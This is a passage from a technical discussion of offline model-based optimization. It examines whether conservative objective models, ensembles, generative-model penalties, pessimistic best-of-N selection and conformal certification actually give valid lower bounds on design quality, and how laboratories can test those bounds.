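Most offline optimizers use a neural network as the surrogate, and none of the provable constructions described earlier gives a useful width for an ordinary trained network. Practical methods therefore imitate a lower bound. How much of the guarantee they keep depends on which of the proof's three inequalities still hold: the validity step, f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂); the maximization step, L(x̂) ≥ L(x_c); and the tightness step, L(x_c) ≥ f(x_c) − 2Γ(x_c).

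### Conservative objective models

An early method lowers the network's predictions in the places where an optimizer is likely to exploit them. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, start from recorded designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. The end points of these searches form a distribution ν. Training then minimizes

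α·(E_ν[f̂] − E_D[f̂]) + ½·E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²],

where E_D is the average over the records. The loss lowers predictions at the end points, raises them at the records and keeps them close to the measured values. The searches start again as the network changes. After training, the final search begins at the design with the highest recorded value and also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

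Their Proposition 1 concludes that, for a large enough α,

E_ν[f̂] ≤ E_ν[f].

This inequality establishes the validity step on average over the end points, but the proof requires it to hold at the design the rule selects. If the network underestimates 99 end points by 0.01 each and overestimates one by 0.9, the average inequality still holds, and the overestimated design probably has the highest prediction.

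A simplified case shows where the average comes from. Suppose the network can take any value at each design, hold ν fixed, and let D(x) be the share of the records at x and ȳ(x) their average value. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f̂(x) = ȳ(x) + α·(1 − ν(x)/D(x)).

The prediction is too low for designs that are more common among the search's end points than in the records, and too high for designs that are less common among them. If every search ends at a recorded design, the average error over ν is α·(1 − Σν(x)²/D(x)), which is never positive. For example, suppose two designs are equally common in the records and have exact values of 0.60 and 0.50, 90% of searches end at the better one, and α is 0.1. The predictions are then 0.52 and 0.58. The average over ν is too low by 0.064, consistent with the proposition, but the network ranks the worse design first and overestimates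 it by 0.08. Later searches would move toward that design and training would lower its prediction again, so the full algorithm may correct some of this error, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also models the network as infinitely wide and assumes that f changes at a limited rate, while the network can change much faster. The necessary α depends on how much ordinary training would overestimate the end points, which the laboratory doesn't know. In practice, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on E_ν[f̂] − E_D[f̂] and let the algorithm adjust α to satisfy it. They use τ = 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones, in standard deviations of the recorded values. If ordinary regression already satisfies the limit, α falls to zero, which removes the penalty. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee validity, even on average. With τ = 0.5, end points that are truly one standard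 deviation worse than the average record could have predictions 1.5 standard deviations too high.

The maximization step still holds for comparisons with the starting design if each gradient step raises the prediction. The tightness step has no stated bound, although the squared-error term discourages large errors on the recorded designs. The method therefore gives no guaranteed lower bound on the value of the design it chooses.

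The experiments nevertheless show that the penalty makes the search more stable. Plain gradient ascent found good designs after a well-chosen number of steps and then got worse, while the conservative model's designs stayed good as the search continued. Over seven tasks, the conservative model's average normalized score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method. These scores measure the best of 128 proposed designs, so a laboratory that could make only one would have had much less reason to prefer the method. The median proposal was worse than the best recorded design on three tasks: 0.386 against 0.399 for superconductors, 0.519 against 0.565 for the shape of a four-legged robot called Ant, and 0.375 against 1.0 for a hopping robot's controller.

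### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and the usual lower bound is their average prediction minus a multiple of their spread:

L(x) = m(x) − β·s(x),

where m(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, describe a bootstrap version, which trains each network on a different resampling of the records and takes the lowest prediction.

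Both versions use the spread of the networks' predictions as a measure of error. If the error of network j is b(x) + e_j(x), where b(x) is the error that all the networks share, the spread depends only on the e_j(x) terms. Adding networks improves the estimate of the spread but gives no information about b(x). Networks with the same architecture, training procedure and data tend to extrapolate in similar ways, so b(x) can be large far from the data even where the networks agree.

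The earlier example of two interfering modifications, each measured 100 times on its own, shows how large this shared error can be. If the noise has scale 0.5 and every network learns to add the two effects, the predictions for the combined design center on 1.0 with a spread of about 0.07. Subtracting twice the spread (β = 2) gives a lower bound of 0.86 for a design whose true value is 0.2. The bound is valid only if β is above 11, which cannot be determined from the records.

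The networks can also agree on a wrong value for a recorded design. If they differ only in their initial weights and all fit the records exactly, they all predict the recorded value of a design measured once, even if noise raised that value. The spread is then zero for the kind of overestimated design that the greedy rule can wrongly choose. Resampling helps because each resampled dataset omits about 37% of the records. But with five networks, about 10% of the records appear in all five datasets, and the networks may still agree on those.

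Taking the minimum of the networks' predictions fails in a similar way. If five networks had independent errors and each overestimated half of the designs, all five would overestimate about 3% of them, or about 31,000 in a list of a million, and the search favors these designs. The maximization step still holds if the search succeeds, and the tightness step is plausible where the networks fit plentiful data and agree. The validity step needs a separate argument that the spread of the predictions bounds their error.

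Trabucco and colleagues also tested ensembles. Gradient ascent on a single network had an average normalized score of 0.750, compared with 0.829 for the ensemble minimum and 0.852 for the ensemble mean. In that comparison, averaging the networks' predictions was enough to improve the score, and using the more pessimistic minimum did slightly worse than averaging.

### Penalizing distance from a generative model

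A search over proteins or DNA can also leave the set of sequences that could work at all. Uehara and colleagues address this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a design in many small steps. Training on a large collection of real sequences teaches it to produce similar ones. Their method, BRAID, then adjusts the model to favor designs with high lower bounds. If p₀ is the distribution of designs from the original model, BRAID looks for the distribution p that maximizes

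E_p[f̂(x) − Γ(x)] − KL(p‖p₀)/η.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖p₀) plays the same role as in the earlier smoothed comparator, but it is now measured from p₀ instead of the data distribution. The exact solution therefore has the same form:

p̂(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(η(f̂(x) − Γ(x))).

Suppose p₀ makes two designs equally likely. One has a prediction of 0.9 and a width of 0.5, and the other has a prediction of 0.6 and a width of 0.05. With η = 20, the tuned model favors the second design by about 20 to 1. Without the widths, it would favor the first by about 400 to 1. The divergence penalty can't replace the width, because a realistic sequence may still be unlike any that the laboratory has measured.

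The paper assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error stays within Γ at every design that p₀ can produce. All three steps then survive in averaged form. For any comparator distribution p,

E_p̂[f] ≥ E_p̂[L] ≥ E_p[L] − KL(p‖p₀)/η ≥ E_p[f] − 2E_p[Γ] − KL(p‖p₀)/η.

The regret bound now has an extra term, which depends on how unusual the comparator p is under the original model. If p consists of the best 1% of that model's output, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6, and the extra term is 0.23 for η = 20. For a single sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰, the term is 2.3, which makes the bound useless when scores lie between 0 and 1. If training stops short of the exact maximum, the shortfall adds to the regret.

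Uehara and colleagues say their theory shows that the tuned model outperforms the best designs in the data. The inequality above implies this only if some comparator exceeds the best recorded design by more than its width and divergence terms. In experiments with DNA, RNA and images, they also report designs better than the best in the data. Those results measure realized improvement and don't test whether Γ covers the error at every design. When the lower bound comes from a neural ensemble, the validity step has the same gap as before. Requiring validity only for designs that p₀ can produce may not help much, since a generative model can give almost any sequence a small nonzero probability.

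For choosing among language-model answers, the full guarantee can be proved without a confidence width for each answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) consider a model that draws answers from a distribution μ and an imperfect reward model f̂ that scores them. They assume only that the squared error of f̂, averaged over μ, is at most ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f̂ is then wrong about the average score of any distribution p by at most √(C_p·ε²), where the coverage coefficient C_p is the average of p/μ over answers drawn from p. Their method maximizes the average reward minus a penalty proportional to C_p. With the right penalty weight, regret against a comparator p is at most a constant times √(C_p·ε²), and they prove that no method can have a better worst-case rate. The regret from drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward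 can grow as √N. On school math problems with the language model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, keeping the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within its margin of error. With the largest reward model, keeping the best answer raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not significant, and the researchers used the best penalty weight for each comparison.

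This argument would apply to any neural surrogate if the records were independent draws from μ, because held-out records could then estimate ε². But the bound grows with C_p, which can be very large. With ε = 0.1 and the normally distributed scores of the earlier example, the bound is 0.74, ignoring constants, for a comparator two standard deviations above the data's average. For a comparator three standard deviations above, it is 9, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

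### Certifying one candidate at a time

A laboratory can also leave the optimizer unchanged and test its proposals afterward. Choi's *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives each candidate a lower bound and keeps only those whose bound exceeds a target score.

The underlying technique, conformal prediction, sets aside some records for calibration and computes the surrogate's overestimate, f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ, on each one. It then subtracts a high quantile of these overestimates from the prediction for a new design to get a lower bound. If the new design comes from the same distribution as the calibration records, its measured value is at or above the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one gives a low bound.

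Optimized candidates come from a distribution p that differs from the calibration records' distribution μ, so each record needs a weight of p(x)/μ(x). This ratio is usually hard to estimate. Choi shows that maximizing the surrogate with an entropy penalty gives a distribution weighted by an exponential of the surrogate's prediction f̂(x). If the calibration records come from the distribution that the optimizer reweights, each weight is therefore proportional to exp(ηf̂(x)) and can be computed directly from the surrogate.

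Coverage still limits what the method can certify. The weighted calculation treats the candidate's own overestimate as possibly infinite, so there is no finite bound when the candidate has more than a fraction δ of the total weight. With 1,000 calibration records of average weight 1 and δ = 0.1, this happens when the candidate's weight exceeds 111, meaning the optimizer produces that design more than 111 times as often as the data distribution does.

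In a synthetic study with a 90% coverage target, the method certified 16.7% of an aggressive set of proposals, and its bounds held 99.0% of the time. The bounds from ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the change of distribution, held only 41.6% of the time. The weights were therefore essential in this setting, but the study was controlled, so the assumptions behind the weights could be made to hold.

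The 90% coverage is an average over candidates and calibration datasets, so it is not a guarantee that holds at all designs. Suppose the bounds for 100 of 1,000 candidates are too high, as 90% coverage allows, and the laboratory certifies 167. All 100 failures could be among those 167, since a bound that is too high is more likely to pass certification. At the 99.0% coverage observed in the study, at most about 6% of the certified candidates could have failed. The validity step therefore holds for a candidate drawn at random, but not for one that the laboratory selects because its bound is high.

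A union bound can restore the validity step for a fixed batch. For 128 candidates and a total δ of 0.05, each bound must hold with probability of about 0.9996. Even without distribution shift, a finite bound at that level requires at least 2,559 calibration records, and unequal weights increase the number. The method does not guarantee how good the comparator is, so it gives a lower bound but no regret bound. That lower bound applies to a new noisy measurement of the design, not to the true score f(x).

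### What the benchmark scores show

Qian and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, ranking 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true normalized value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Two tasks involve designing four-legged robots (Ant and D'Kitty), one superconductors, and two DNA sequences of 8 and 10 letters. Besides conservative objective models, the comparison includes IOM, which trains the surrogate to use features that stay reliable outside the data, and RoMA, which adjusts the surrogate to make it more robust.

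| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Mean rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Conservative objective models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
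| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| IOM | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.491 | 0.925 | 0.628 | 14.1 |
| RoMA | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 20.1 |

Conservative objective models did much better than plain gradient ascent on Ant and somewhat better on D'Kitty, but slightly worse on the other three tasks. Using the ensemble minimum hardly changed the result of plain ascent on Ant, and even its best proposal there scored half as much as the best recorded design. Qian and colleagues' own path-based method had the best mean rank, 3.1. They took most of the other results from an earlier paper that used the same protocol, so small differences in rank mean little.

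These scores show whether a method tends to find good designs on tasks of this kind, but they are weak evidence about a worst-case guarantee. Scoring only the best of 128 proposals hides most failures. If each proposal independently had a 3% chance of being good, a batch would contain a good one 98% of the time. Eight runs are also too few to check a 5% failure rate. Even if none of them failed, the true rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

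The 8-letter DNA task can't penalize a method for proposing sequences outside its data. Trabucco and colleagues explain that the full dataset contains every possible sequence and that the methods see only the lower-scoring half. Every unseen sequence therefore scores at least as high as the best one in the data, so a method could beat that score by choosing an unseen sequence at random. In the superconductor task, the "true" scores come from a random forest, which is itself a learned model and may be wrong about unusual materials.

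A benchmark could test validity directly if researchers published L(x̂) beside the true score. The bound fails in any run where the true score is below L(x̂), and repeated runs would show how often this happens. The tables include only the true scores. The Ant results don't prove that the ensemble bound was invalid, because a valid bound could have been very loose at the best recorded design.

### Signs that a neural lower bound is invalid

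The most direct test is to train on part of the data and count how many held-out designs score below L. If each bound should hold with probability 95%, about 10 of 200 held-out designs may score below it. If the failures were independent, 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The test is stricter for a bound meant to hold at every design at once, because even one clear violation should occur in at most 5% of datasets. Noise can put a measurement below L even when the true value is not, so repeating the measurements of apparent violations helps identify the real ones.

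Held-out designs must also resemble the ones the optimizer will propose, as Choi's result for ordinary conformal prediction shows. For proteins, the laboratory could hold out certain combinations of substitutions, as in the earlier check of an additive model, or the variants with the most substitutions. Holding out the highest-scoring designs makes the test too easy, because their scores are less likely to fall below any bound.

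A laboratory can sometimes show that a claimed lower bound is false without new measurements. The bound is false if it exceeds the highest physically possible score or an independently justified upper bound for the same design. With conservative objective models, the laboratory can also compare the predictions for recorded designs with their measurements, because the training loss pushes those predictions up. If the predictions exceed averages of many repeated measurements by more than noise can explain, the model isn't a lower bound even where it has data.

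An ensemble's bound is suspect if the ensemble's spread stays small as designs move away from the records, or if L keeps rising along the search path. Neither sign proves that the bound is invalid, because f may be easy to predict in that region or may improve along the path. Training more networks with the same architecture is a weak check, since they can repeat the same error. A different kind of model that also fits the records is a better check. If it predicts a much lower score for x̂, the data don't determine the value there, and the ensemble's width should have been large enough to include the lower prediction.

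Finally, the laboratory should test the bound on the designs that the pessimistic rule selects, because a bound can hold for typical held-out designs and fail for the one with the highest L. The laboratory can hide a group of measured designs, train on the others, use the rule to choose a design from the hidden group, and compare that design's measurements with its bound. Repeating this with different groups shows how often the bound fails for designs chosen this way.
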